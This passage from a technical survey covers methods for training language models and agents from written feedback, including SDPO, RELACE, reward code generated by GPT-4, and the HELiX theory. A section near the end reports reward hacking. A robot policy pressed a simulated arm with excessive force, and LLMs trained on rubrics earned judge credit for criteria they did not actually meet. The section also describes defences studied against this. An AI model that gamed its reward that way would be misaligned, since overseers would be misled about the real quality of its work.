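Feedback Descent (Lee et al., 2025) improves text by comparing pairs of versions. Like GEPA, it doesn't update the model's weights. It made no difference on the puzzles but beat GRPO on LitBench. This may be because advice about good stories is easy to put into words, whereas an 8B model may need training to search a grid reliably.

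Song and colleagues tested whether the content of the critiques mattered by replacing each one with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on Knights and Knaves and on MATH-500.

This leaves open how much the learner gained from the larger model's knowledge. In one published example, the learner concludes that a grid has no route to the goal. The critique lists every cell on a working route, which amounts to a demonstration, since the learner only has to turn the list into moves. Such critiques were useful, because the learner trained with ordinary GRPO got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. But the main comparison has no baseline trained directly on the larger model's solutions, so it can't show whether critiques work better than demonstrations from the same source.

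A correct revision can also contain poor reasoning. In a published Knights and Knaves example, the revised answer identifies all five characters correctly, but its written steps recommend a truth table and a search for contradictions without carrying out either. Self-distillation would reward the whole text, including those steps.

A model trained with feedback modelling can also criticise and revise its own answers when no one else is available. In tests with up to five rounds of self-criticism, most of the improvement came in the first few rounds.

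### SDPO: rescoring the original answer

Hübotter and colleagues use the term "self-teacher" for the model when its prompt also contains the feedback f. The self-teacher has the same weights as the learner, or a slowly changing version of them. The feedback can be an error message, a failed test or a correct answer from another attempt in the same group.

The self-teacher doesn't write anything. It goes through the learner's original answer y and, at each position, gives a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards these by minimising

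L = Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ),

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is 0 if they match. Training holds the self-teacher's side fixed. Otherwise, the self-teacher could reduce the loss by ignoring the feedback.

The update has the same form as GRPO's, but every possible token v at every position has its own advantage:

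Aₜ(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y₍<t₎) / π(v | x, y₍<t₎) ].

In one of the paper's examples, the model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n," and nobody has to supply the corrected code. If the learner gave the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the self-teacher gives it 0.1, that token's advantage is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.2. If the probability of a closing bracket in its place rises from 0.05 to 0.8, the bracket's advantage is 2.8. Tokens that the feedback doesn't affect have advantages near 0, whereas GRPO would penalise every token in the function equally.

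Rescoring an answer is much faster than generating one, so SDPO adds little computing time per training step. SDPO also avoids the off-policy problem in RLTF's self-distillation, because the learner trains on its own answers.

### SDPO compared with GRPO

Hübotter and colleagues first tested SDPO on tasks with no written feedback, where the self-teacher saw a successful attempt from the same group. If no attempt in the group succeeded, the self-teacher had no extra information. The table gives the best accuracy reached within five hours of training.

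| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5% | 80.9% | 56.7% | 80.0% |
| Physics | 72.7% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| Biology | 59.9% | 56.8% | 55.8% | 52.8% |
| Materials science | 77.1% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 79.1% |
| Tool use | 67.7% | 68.5% | 65.0% | 62.1% |

SDPO scored higher than GRPO in seven of the ten comparisons, while GRPO scored higher in both biology comparisons and one tool-use comparison. SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%, but roughly 70% of that gap comes from one result, Olmo3-7B on chemistry.

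The main test with written feedback used 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, where failed programs return error messages and failed test cases. With Qwen3-8B, SDPO reached 48.8% accuracy and GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy after generating a quarter as many answers.

The set-up appears to use the same 131 problems for training and testing, with only half of the unit tests held back. If so, the result measures how quickly the model learned to solve these problems, not how well it would do on new ones. The paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% without practising on the problems, would also be uninformative. The science and tool-use experiments did test on separate questions, so they are better evidence of generalisation within a subject.

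Part of SDPO's gain over GRPO on LiveCodeBench came from the information in the feedback and part from scoring each token separately. When the researchers averaged its advantages into a single number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, but by less.

### What the self-teacher needs

The next table shows how SDPO did on LiveCodeBench after 60 training steps with different kinds of feedback. The middle column gives the accuracy of the untrained self-teacher when it wrote its own answers.

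| Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt | Self-teacher before training | Learner after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and failed tests | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct answer from the same group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the learner's original answer | 39.3% | 44.5% |

Error messages alone weren't enough to beat GRPO's final 41.2%, although GRPO trained for longer. Error messages helped most when combined with a correct answer. Including the original answer in the prompt made results worse, because the self-teacher tended to stick to it. With the original in the prompt, 30% of its new programs produced the same output as the original, compared with 10% without it.

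SDPO also needs a model that can use feedback well. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. Combining the two methods' advantage estimates helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt the 8B one.

The self-teacher can't change too quickly either. When it always used the learner's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Accuracy reached 48.8% with the self-teacher frozen at its starting weights, and 49% to 51% when its weights changed slowly. The learner could therefore end up better than the self-teacher it started with.

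Training a model on one task can make it worse at others. The average score on tests of instruction-following, writing and general knowledge fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO, 41.8% with GRPO and 41.4% with fine-tuning on the self-teacher's answers. The drop was smallest with SDPO, but the differences are small.

### Learning before the first success

Hübotter and colleagues also applied SDPO to one very hard programming problem at a time, aiming to find any solution. GRPO can't learn here until an attempt succeeds, but SDPO can learn from the error messages.

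One SDPO experiment used nine problems on which Qwen3-8B almost never succeeded in 64 tries. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model. Keeping the feedback in the prompt and trying again did worse, at 35.6%, perhaps because the prompt eventually ran out of room. On one problem, only SDPO found a solution, after 321 attempts.

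The self-teacher could rarely solve these problems. On 78% of a larger set of 19 hard problems, its initial success rate was exactly 0. It could still identify tokens that the error messages made less plausible, and many small corrections eventually led to a solution. This is stronger evidence for SDPO than the main LiveCodeBench result, because the benefit doesn't depend on having a correct answer to copy. But the sample is small and includes only problems that at least one of the three methods solved.

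### RELACE: scoring actions once the outcome is known

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses a similar rescoring step for agents that take many actions before receiving a reward. The feedback is the agent's final observation. After an attempt, the model scores each action twice, once with the original prompt and once with the final observation added. Each action's weight is the ratio of its two scores, divided by the average ratio for the attempt.

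Suppose an agent fetches the red key but makes a pointless trip to the third room on the way. The scores might be as follows.

| Action | Original score | Score with the outcome | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the red key | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 2.00 |
| Walk to the third room | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Return to the entrance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

RELACE multiplies the reward by these weights, then compares each action's weighted reward with those of other actions the agent took in the same situation. It adds this comparison to the usual GRPO advantage, so picking up the key can get more credit than the detour.

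SDPO uses the change in probability directly as the advantage, so the model can learn from a failure. RELACE only redistributes the reward, so if the reward is 0, every weighted reward is 0 and the agent still learns nothing from a group of failures.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, RELACE succeeded on 96.4% of household tasks in the text-based simulation ALFWorld, compared with 77.9% for GRPO. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, it reached 79.4%, compared with 71.4% for GRPO and 78.7% for the best rival method. Most of the baseline figures come from other papers, and SDPO isn't one of the baselines. Dividing by the original score seems to matter, since a version that used only the score with the outcome reached 75.8% on WebShop. Without the division, an action can get a high weight simply because it was always likely.

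Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as measures of relevance, not cause. Knowing that the key reached the entrance makes "return to the entrance" more plausible, whether or not the agent took a sensible route.

### Tests by another group

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Its method, also called MulFeRL, requests a critique only if all eight attempts at a question fail. The model then tries again with the critique in its prompt, for up to two more rounds. If the new group contains both successes and failures, GRPO trains the model on it. If every new attempt succeeds, a separate loss contrasts the successes with the earlier failures.

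The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, tested without critiques. For the last column, an untrained copy of the learner, rather than GPT-4o, wrote the training critiques.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o critiques | Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o critiques | Qwen3-4B, its own critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (no critiques) | 39.6% | 61.2% | – |
| SDPO | 38.8% | 61.5% | 60.1% |
| RLTF, feedback modelling | 39.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |
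| Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 63.7% | 61.4% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% | 65.6% |

SDPO and RLTF barely differed from GRPO here, and with the learner's own critiques both did worse than GRPO. This supports the suspicion that RLTF's large gains on puzzles were due in large part to the 235B critic. With Zhang and colleagues' Critique-GRPO, however, Qwen3-8B did almost as well with its own critiques (68.1%) as with GPT-4o's (68.3%), perhaps because a stronger learner is a better critic.

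Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, MulFeRL, and may have put less effort into tuning the others. MulFeRL can also use 24 attempts on a hard question, and they report that it takes more resources to train than the reinforcement learning baselines. SDPO received GPT-4o's comments on mathematics in this test, whereas its good results on code came from using error messages. The comparison leaves out RLTF's self-distillation, so none of these papers tests that method directly against SDPO. Hübotter and colleagues argue that learning from the teacher's own answers works much less well than SDPO, but their evidence comes from a simpler method, fine-tuning on the successful answers.

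After a critique, MulFeRL trains the model with that critique still in the prompt, yet the model's first answers improved. In their work on RLTF, Song and colleagues mostly found that such training did not carry over to first answers. MulFeRL puts the critique in a fixed place inside the model's reasoning, but using an ordinary prompt instead lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points on two benchmarks, so the placement explains little of the difference. MulFeRL's focus on questions where every attempt failed may matter more.

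### Shorter answers and lost doubts

On average, SDPO's answers on the science and tool-use tasks were less than a third as long as GRPO's. Hübotter and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because much of the extra text in GRPO's answers was repetition. In one chemistry example, the GRPO model used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and chose the wrong option, while the SDPO model chose the right one in 764 tokens.

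Li and colleagues raise the opposite concern, citing a 2026 paper by Jeonghye Kim and colleagues on why self-distillation sometimes harms reasoning. A self-teacher that has been shown a correct answer may express little doubt and rarely check its work. A learner trained to copy the teacher's probabilities may become just as confident without having seen the answer, and catch fewer of its own mistakes.

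Li and colleagues found no dramatic harm in their tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions outside the training data, SDPO scored within a point of GRPO for both models. But the chemistry example gives some reason for caution. The short answer contains no calculation and relies on the range in which molecules of this kind typically fall, which would not work for an exceptional molecule.

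## Turning comments into a reward function

A comment on one attempt can also reveal what the speaker wants in general. If someone tells a household robot "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen", the robot can store a negative value for being in the kitchen with that person and use it in every later task. These methods turn comments into a reward function, which the agent then uses to plan or train. The stored reward holds less information than the comment did, and an agent that optimises it may score well by doing things the speaker never wanted.

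### From a comment to features and a sentiment

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, assume that the teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features,

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K.

Each feature counts something, such as the blue squares an agent collects, and its weight is how much the teacher likes or dislikes the thing counted. To work out the weights, the learner extracts from each comment a sentiment, which is a positive or negative number, and the features the comment is about. Which features it extracts depends on the kind of comment.

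| Kind of comment | Example | Features it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | "Good job" | Everything the agent just collected |
| Imperative | "Top left would have been better" | The objects in the top left corner |
| Descriptive | "I think Yellow is bad" | Yellow |

An existing program for analysing social media posts measures the sentiment of each comment. A small classifier sorts the comments by type, and a list of synonyms maps words like "magenta" to the feature "pink".

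### Updating the weights

The learner treats the sentiment ζ as a noisy measurement of the combined weight of those features,

ζ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K + noise,

and updates its beliefs about the weights with Bayes' rule. Suppose there are three colours, each with an unknown weight that has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. After one comment, the new estimate of each weight is

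wᵢ = ζfᵢ / (f₁² + f₂² + f₃² + 1).

Suppose the agent collects a blue, a pink and a yellow object, and the teacher replies, "The blue ones were a mistake." The comment's sentiment is −1 and its only feature is blue, so blue's weight moves to −1/(1 + 1) = −0.5 and the other two stay at 0. If the teacher instead gave only a score of −1 for the episode, it would apply to all three colours, and each weight would move to −1/(3 + 1) = −0.25.

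Repeating the same score would lower all three weights further but never separate them. The learner would need scores for episodes with different mixtures of colours to do that. The comment's advantage depends on the classifier interpreting it correctly. If the classifier wrongly treated it as feedback on the whole episode, the update would be the same as for the bare score.

### Tests with human teachers

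Sumers and colleagues first had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a level with 20 coloured shapes. The other player, the teacher, could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages afterwards. Over ten levels, teachers tended to start with descriptions and move to praise or criticism as their partner improved. Only 6% of episodes included an imperative comment.

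Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The table gives the average score as a share of the best possible score.

| Learner | Score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human (from the first experiment) | 44.3% |

The literal learner works as described above, and the pragmatic learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. It treats a comment with no clear sentiment, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowers the weights of features that a comment leaves out. The neural network learned from the earlier conversations to predict the weights directly. It often misread negative descriptions, which were rare in its training data.

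The human learners had the advantage of seeing their score after each level, while the programs benefited from synonym lists that the researchers had built for this game. The second pragmatic assumption also suits a game in which teachers name the valuable objects, but it would be risky in a home, where people rarely mention everything they care about.

Each level had a new layout, so these scores already measure how well the inferred weights carry over. In a further test, the pragmatic learner used comments from many teachers and averaged 52.5% on 100 other levels.

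The main limitation is the fixed list of features. A teacher who dislikes noise can't teach that preference to a learner that has no feature for noise. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to revise the features as well as the weights. Other work combines comments with a second signal to resolve ambiguity. *QuickLAP* (2025) adds a person's physical corrections of the robot to the same Bayesian update, and *Masked IRL* (2025) uses demonstrations.

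### Reward functions written as code

A weighted sum is a poor fit for a task with stages, such as reaching for a cube, gripping it and then lifting it. A program can give a different reward at each stage. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) has GPT-4 write the reward as Python code from the task and a description of the simulated environment. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy with that reward. A user watches a video of the result and comments on it, GPT-4 revises the code, and training starts again.

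Even without comments, the generated rewards did about as well as experts' rewards, or better, on 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks. Xie and colleagues tested comments on only two tasks. In one, a four-legged robot told to lie down did so upside down, and a comment about its torso fixed this. In the other, a robot arm's success rate at stacking one cube on another rose from about zero to nearly 100% after two rounds of comments when GPT-4 was given an example of reward code for another task before writing its first draft. Without the example, comments helped less. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, so the test doesn't show how well ordinary users would do.

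*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) searches more widely. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. The system trains a policy with each and keeps the program whose policy does best on the task's own measure of success. GPT-4 then reads a summary of how each part of that reward changed during training and writes new versions for the next round. Without these summaries, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

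Eureka matched or beat the experts' rewards on 24 of 29 tasks. However, it ran the whole search five times per task, training up to 400 policies, and it needed a reliable measure of success to choose between them. These results support automated search more than learning from comments.

Ma and colleagues also ran a small test in which they replaced the automatic summaries with a person's comments to teach a simulated humanoid to run. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the result to that of Eureka's best automatic reward. The robot ran a little slower but had a steadier gait, which the person had asked for and the success measure did not include.

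Both methods need few comments but many attempts, because every revision of the reward code means training another policy. For Text2Reward, each training run took between half an hour and ten hours. CARD avoids some of this training by first checking whether a new reward ranks stored successes above stored failures.

### Which refinements help

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods for writing and revising reward code, giving each the same training budget. REvolve, which evolves several groups of reward programs in parallel, performed best on three of four sets of simulated robot tasks. Of the 30 design choices the researchers tested, only four clearly helped. Two of these were summarising the feedback before showing it to the model and showing the model the last four turns of its work.

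The new methods ERA-S and ERA-U combine a few simple choices, and they ranked first and second across 21 tasks. ERA-U uses a vision-language model instead of the benchmark's score to evaluate its attempts, so it can work on tasks that have no built-in measure of success.

### Rewards for the criticised words

A critique of a language model's answer often concerns only a few words. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns such critiques into rewards for those words in three steps.

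1. GPT-4o writes a critique of each answer, then quotes the phrases that the critique praises or faults.
2. A smaller model learns to produce the same kind of critique and quotations.
3. During reinforcement learning, this smaller model marks each new answer. Tokens in praised phrases get +1, tokens in faulted phrases get −1, and all others get 0.

The learner trains on these rewards with PPO. The table compares the method with ordinary PPO, which used one score per answer, and with a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first writing a critique.

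| Task | PPO | Text2Grad without critiques | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (overlap with human-written ones) | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code (average accuracy on four tests) | 62.5% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Open questions (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |

Training without critiques left the code model below its original score of 61.1%. Locating the errors is therefore useful only if the marking is good, and GPT-4o marked better after explaining its reasons. Labelling about 70% of the tokens in the summaries, instead of 30%, also lowered the score, to 0.196.

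The smaller model is much more reliable on code than on open questions. Of the tokens the smaller model marked as bad, GPT-4o also marked 84% as bad on code and 46% on open questions. The smaller model also missed 78% of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as bad on open questions.

### What gets lost and what remains useful

A reward of −1 marks where an error is but not how to fix it. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique includes the fix, which is that the function should have tried joining two strings in both orders. The reward only penalizes the faulty loop, so the learner has to find the correction by trial and error. SDPO's self-teacher also scores tokens, but it can raise the probability of a specific replacement.

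Omissions are an even poorer fit, because missing words have no tokens to penalise. Another critique was that a summary left out a writer's fear of rejection. GPT-4o marked "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as the bad phrases, presumably because they took up space. A learner could delete both phrases and still leave out the fear.

Scores from different tasks are also hard to compare. Luo and colleagues, who condition the policy on the critique itself, point out that praise is much easier to earn on a simple mathematics problem than on a hard coding task. If praise on both tasks becomes the same reward, training may favour the easy one.

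One advantage of a stored reward is that people can read it. Xie and colleagues read the generated code and found that one door-opening policy had learned faster than the experts' version because its reward left out the final stage of holding the door steady. But people can't always predict from the code how well a reward will work. Some of Eureka's best rewards were negatively correlated with the experts' rewards, so an expert reading them might have expected them to fail.

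A stored reward can also be used for more than one task. Ma and colleagues used one reward to teach a simulated hand first to turn a pen to any given angle, and then to spin it through a sequence of angles. *MLREF* (2026) reuses individual modules of reward code.

### When the policy exploits the reward

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model-judged reward as

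score = true quality + bias + noise.

The noise averages out over many attempts, but the bias doesn't. If a judge gives longer answers higher scores, the learner can raise its score by writing more without improving the content. In this account, reward hacking means that training increases the bias term.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark even though it at one point pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters found all 9 unnatural.

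The benchmark's own reward was at fault as well as the reward code, because it was also easy to exploit. The researchers scripted two policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these earned similar scores. The ratings came from only two people, who both co-wrote the paper, but few people would call hopping backwards a normal walk.

For language models, the most detailed measurements concern rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions the main side effects". A judge model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly credited but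 all three models on a stronger panel rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the apparent progress late in training with the weak judge was therefore false. Both judges mistakenly gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic.

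### Defences

A stronger judge is the most obvious defence and helps a great deal, as the table shows, but it is more expensive to run on every attempt.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the cheap judge but ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't always earn reward. It scores all attempts at the same prompt on the same criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparisons fair. The table shows how a stronger judge rated Qwen3-8B on science questions.

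| Training | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 50% dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping criteria raised quality by 7 points late in training, but quality still fell far below its peak. On medical questions the gain was about 2 points. Stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given 67.5%, so early stopping would have helped more than dropping criteria.

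The training score keeps rising past that point and so can't be used to find it. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require another judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks while the model is really learning to meet the rubric. In all four of their training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

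When rewards are based on video, the video has to show what the judge needs to assess. Human ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark on simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but poorly on assistive tasks (0.36), where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* therefore recommends giving model judges measurements such as speed along with the images. In that study, a model judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and the researchers noticed only when they watched the clips themselves.

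A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair such defects in the rubric before training begins.

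## HELiX: how much faster critiques can be than rewards

In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu and colleagues measure how much the extra information in a critique helps learning. In some of their examples, critiques make a problem exponentially easier to learn. Their algorithm, HELiX, has a regret bound that depends on how informative the feedback is.

### Acting without seeing the reward

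The setting is called learning from language feedback, after the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues. In each round the agent chooses an action a, which can be a single move or a whole written solution. It receives feedback o in words and, as with LORIL, earns a reward between 0 and 1 that it never sees.

The agent learns by comparing hypotheses about the task. A hypothesis η is a description that determines the reward and feedback for every action. For an agent that recommends films, a hypothesis might be that the user likes recent fantasy films.

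1. One of the agent's hypotheses is true, and the agent can work out what reward each action would earn under any of them.
2. The agent has a verifier, which checks whether a hypothesis fits the feedback. It gives a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that η is consistent with feedback o on action a.
3. The feedback is unbiased. If η is true, no other hypothesis has a lower average loss.

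The agent only has to recognise when a comment contradicts a guess, which is usually easier than predicting what the feedback provider will say.

Xu and colleagues illustrate the verifier with a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent bets on heads or tails, and the feedback is "match" or "miss". The verifier gives a loss of 1 to any hypothesis that makes the feedback impossible, and 0 to the others. If the agent bets on heads and gets "match", the verifier rules out the hypothesis that the probability is 0 and gives it a loss of 1. The other two hypotheses get a loss of 0, though neither has been confirmed.

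This verifier can never separate 0.1 from 0.5, because both allow every outcome. If the feedback also mentioned that the coin seemed to favour tails, a better verifier could rule out 0.5. But the agent doesn't need to know the exact probability, because tails is at least as good a bet as heads under all three hypotheses.

### How many actions can still surprise the agent

Xu and colleagues measure how hard a problem is by adapting the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. Suppose an agent tries a list of actions in order. An action's reward can surprise the agent if two hypotheses agree on the rewards of all earlier actions but disagree on the reward of this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list in which every action's reward can surprise the agent.

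Suppose an agent has to guess a hidden three-bit pattern and earns a reward of 1 only for the right guess. Each wrong guess rules out one of the eight patterns. The agent can be unsure of the result of each of its first seven guesses, but after seven failures it knows that the eighth pattern is right. The eluder dimension is therefore 7.

The transfer eluder dimension counts surprises about the reward after the agent has taken in the feedback. Formally, action a holds no surprise after actions a₁ to aₙ, with a tolerance of ε, if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

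Σᵢ [average of ℓ(aᵢ, o, η) − lowest possible average] ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε. Here r_η is the reward under η, and the averages are over the feedback the agent would get if η′ were true. The sum therefore measures how badly η fits the feedback when η′ is the truth.

If the feedback marks each bit of a guess as right or wrong, one guess reveals the target, so the transfer eluder dimension is 1. With 20 bits it is still 1, while the eluder dimension for rewards is about a million. If the feedback is random text, the agent never learns anything, so the transfer eluder dimension is infinite.

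### Finding a hidden sequence

The main example is a problem with L steps and S options at each step, where only one sequence of options is correct. The table shows the transfer eluder dimension for each of the paper's four kinds of feedback, ignoring constants. The last column gives the average number of failures for an agent that starts with no information about the answer, trusts the feedback and never repeats a mistake.

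| Feedback | Dimension | With S = 10 and L = 5 | Average failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | S^L | 100,000 | About 50,000 |
| Place of the first error | S · L | 50 | 22.5 |
| Correction of the first error | L | 5 | 4.5 |
| Demonstration | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only a reward, each failure rules out a single sequence. If the agent knows that its first error is in step 3, it knows that steps 1 and 2 are right and can cross off one option for step 3. So it can solve the steps one at a time, trying at most nine wrong options for each. If the feedback also gives the correct option, the agent doesn't need to search within a step.

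With a sixth step, the four dimensions would be 1,000,000, 60, 6 and 1. The advantage of critiques over rewards therefore grows quickly as the task gets longer.

The example exaggerates the advantage of critiques over rewards for an agent that already knows something. If a language model has a 50% chance of getting each of the five steps right, it finds the whole sequence about once in 32 attempts, so rewards may be enough.

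### When critiques are no harder than rewards

A critique can also be less useful than a reward. "Nicely written" tells the agent nothing about whether the answer is correct. Xu and colleagues call feedback discriminative if the verifier can detect any difference that would affect the reward. For some constant C and every true hypothesis η, alternative η′ and action a, this requires

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)|² ≤ C · (average loss of η′ − lowest possible average loss).

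If the feedback is discriminative, the transfer eluder dimension is provably no larger than the eluder dimension for rewards, once the loss is multiplied by C. The sum in the definition is then at least the total squared difference in rewards, so two hypotheses that both fit the feedback must also agree on the rewards of the actions tried so far.

Feedback can help without being discriminative. If a user says which of two answers is better, the agent learns their order but not how much reward either earned. An expert's demonstration shows the agent a good action but may reveal little about the value of other actions.

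### The algorithm

HELiX stands for "Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration". It repeats three steps.

1. **Eliminate.** Keep the hypotheses whose average loss so far is close to the lowest.
2. **Exploit.** If one action is best under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. **Explore.** Otherwise, find the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis promises for any action, and take that action.

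Suppose the building with the keys also has a green key in the first room, next to the red one. The agent has three hypotheses about what the user wants.

| Hypothesis | Reward for red | Reward for green | Reward for blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any key from the first room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The blue key | 0 | 0 | 1 |

No key is best under all three hypotheses, so the agent explores. Each key could earn 1, and the agent happens to choose the blue one. The user replies, "Not that one," which eliminates the third hypothesis. Red is best under both remaining hypotheses, so HELiX brings the red key from then on. It never needs to find out whether the green key would have been acceptable. An agent that only explored might have tried the green key next and earned nothing.

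### The regret bound

Xu and colleagues prove that over T rounds,

Regret(T) ≤ C · T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √d,

ignoring further logarithmic factors. C is a constant, d is the transfer eluder dimension, and N is roughly the number of hypotheses that the verifier can tell apart.

As in LORIL's proof, optimism limits the regret in a single round. As long as the true hypothesis remains, that regret is at most the gap between what some remaining hypothesis predicts for the chosen action and what that action really earns. The number of rounds in which this gap can exceed ε is at most

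(3β/ε² + 1) · d,

where β is the extra total loss that HELiX tolerates before it drops a hypothesis. Adding up the gaps gives a regret of about 2√(3dβT).

How fast regret grows depends on β. If we know only that the verifier's loss lies between 0 and 1, chance alone can add a total loss of order √T to the true hypothesis. β must therefore be of order √T, which leads to the T^(3/4) in the bound. In a more favourable case, the agent can convert each piece of feedback into a score whose average is the hidden reward. If the loss is the squared difference between this score and the predicted reward, β can stay almost constant, and regret grows only as √T. Over a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 32 times as large as √T.

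Standard algorithms that learn from rewards achieve the √T rate. So even if critiques give a problem a smaller dimension, the general bound for HELiX can be worse than the bound for learning from rewards. The theory therefore doesn't prove that an agent learning from critiques always has less regret than one learning from rewards.

The bound is also very loose for the hidden sequence. With corrections, d is at most 5 and there are 100,000 hypotheses. Using the constants in the proof, the bound falls below T, the most an agent could lose, only after about 370,000 rounds. An agent that trusted the corrections would fail at most five times, but HELiX allows for noisy feedback, so it keeps a wrong hypothesis until the evidence against it is too strong to be noise.

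Occasional mistakes by the verifier don't affect the bound if they cancel out on average, but systematic mistakes do. If the verifier's average loss is off by Δ, the extra regret per round is of order √Δ, so an error of 0.01 could add about 0.1 to the regret in each round, however long the agent learns. If the agent misjudges the rewards under each hypothesis by up to δ, the bound rises by about 2δ per round.

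### Battleship and Minesweeper

The theoretical algorithm searches every hypothesis and action, which is impossible when both are pieces of text. In the practical version, a language model carries out each step.

1. The model writes three hypotheses that fit the history of the game, along with the best action for each. Its own judgement replaces the verifier.
2. It scores every action under every hypothesis from 0 to 1.
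3. If one action has the highest score under all three hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest score overall. Ties go to the idea that the model wrote first.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to sink three hidden ships on a grid. In Minesweeper, it had 20 turns to uncover the safe squares. HELiX earned more reward in both games than a baseline that wrote one hypothesis and acted on it, by a large margin in Minesweeper. HELiX did worse without its exploit step.

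HELiX used about four times as many tokens as the baseline. The main comparison does not include a simpler method that used a similar number of tokens, such as sampling several actions and choosing the most common one. Part of the gain may therefore come from the extra computation.

The explore step may also do less than the theory suggests. The model writes each action to suit a particular hypothesis, so nearly every hypothesis has an action that scores close to 1. Ties are therefore likely, and when they happen HELiX chooses the model's first idea, much like the baseline. Another version, which did better than ordinary HELiX in both games, subtracts the average score of random actions to penalise vague hypotheses such as "fire anywhere on the map".

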